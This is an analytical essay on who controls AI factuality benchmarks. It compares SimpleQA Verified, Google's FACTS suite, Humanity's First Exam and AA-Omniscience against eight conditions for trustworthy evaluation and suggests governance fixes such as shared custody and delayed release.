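Shared control does the most to make a developer's benchmark trustworthy, because it takes custody of the test away from the developer. AILuminate is a working example, though it tests safety rather than factuality. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. MLCommons runs the official test, grades responses with several judge models combined, and publishes the results for all the systems it tests. It also requires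 companies that quote their grade to state the language, the benchmark version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result.

But the companies being tested are also involved here. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic, alongside AVERI, among the organisations in the working group behind the benchmark. This is less worrying than control by one company because rivals have a reason to object to a rule that favours one of them, though they have less reason to object if it makes all their models look better. A shared factuality test could reduce the remaining risk by having each company contribute questions and scoring its models only on those from other contributors.

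Delayed release would be the easiest of the three for FACTS to adopt, and it would let outsiders check the whole answer key. Shared control would do more to protect future questions from the author. Finding out whether Google has written other factuality tests without publishing the results would still take an audit.

### How four benchmarks measure up

The table applies the eight conditions to three Google benchmarks and to AA-Omniscience, the recall test from Artificial Analysis. "Undisclosed" means that the author hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether the condition is met. A dash means that the condition doesn't apply or that there is too little evidence to judge.

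| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS suite | Humanity's First Exam | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake and model builders' access disclosed | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Scoring rule published in advance | Partly met | Undisclosed | Partly met | Partly met |
| Private questions outside developers' control | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| Runs and grading by outsiders | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
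| Judges from several makers | Unmet | Partly met | – | Unmet |
| Separate public and private scores | Unmet | Unmet | – | Partly met |
| Errors corrected and old questions replaced | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Author's losses published | Undisclosed | Partly met | Met | – |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. FACTS gets no credit for its private questions because Kaggle, which holds them, belongs to Google. SimpleQA Verified has no private questions, but it does better on outside runs because Epoch AI independently tests models on it.

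On scoring rules, SimpleQA Verified gets partial credit because it took its F1 score from OpenAI's original test, although Google rewrote the grading instructions. Humanity's First Exam also gets partial credit because Google built the prompts in families of four to suit the scoring rule, so it must have chosen the rule before it had the final results. Artificial Analysis had been using its index for almost a year before it tested models on the revised questions.

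A benchmark can fail a condition without suffering the harm that condition is meant to prevent. For example, SimpleQA Verified has only one judge, but that judge is an OpenAI model, which is unlikely to favour Gemini.

AA-Omniscience meets the most conditions, partly because the firm that runs it sells no model and so has fewer conflicts of interest. Its questions still pass through developers' servers whenever the firm tests a commercial model, but enclaves could prevent that exposure.

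FACTS fully meets none of the eight conditions. Its ranking may still be right, and outside tests support Gemini 3 Pro's first place on recall. But readers needed those tests because FACTS alone left them too much to take on trust.

Google could fix part of this within days. It has every model's public and private scores and could publish them side by side. It could also say who has access to the private questions and have another company's model regrade the public Search answers. Independent custody would take longer, because Google already knows the existing private questions and a custodian such as MLCommons would have to commission new ones.
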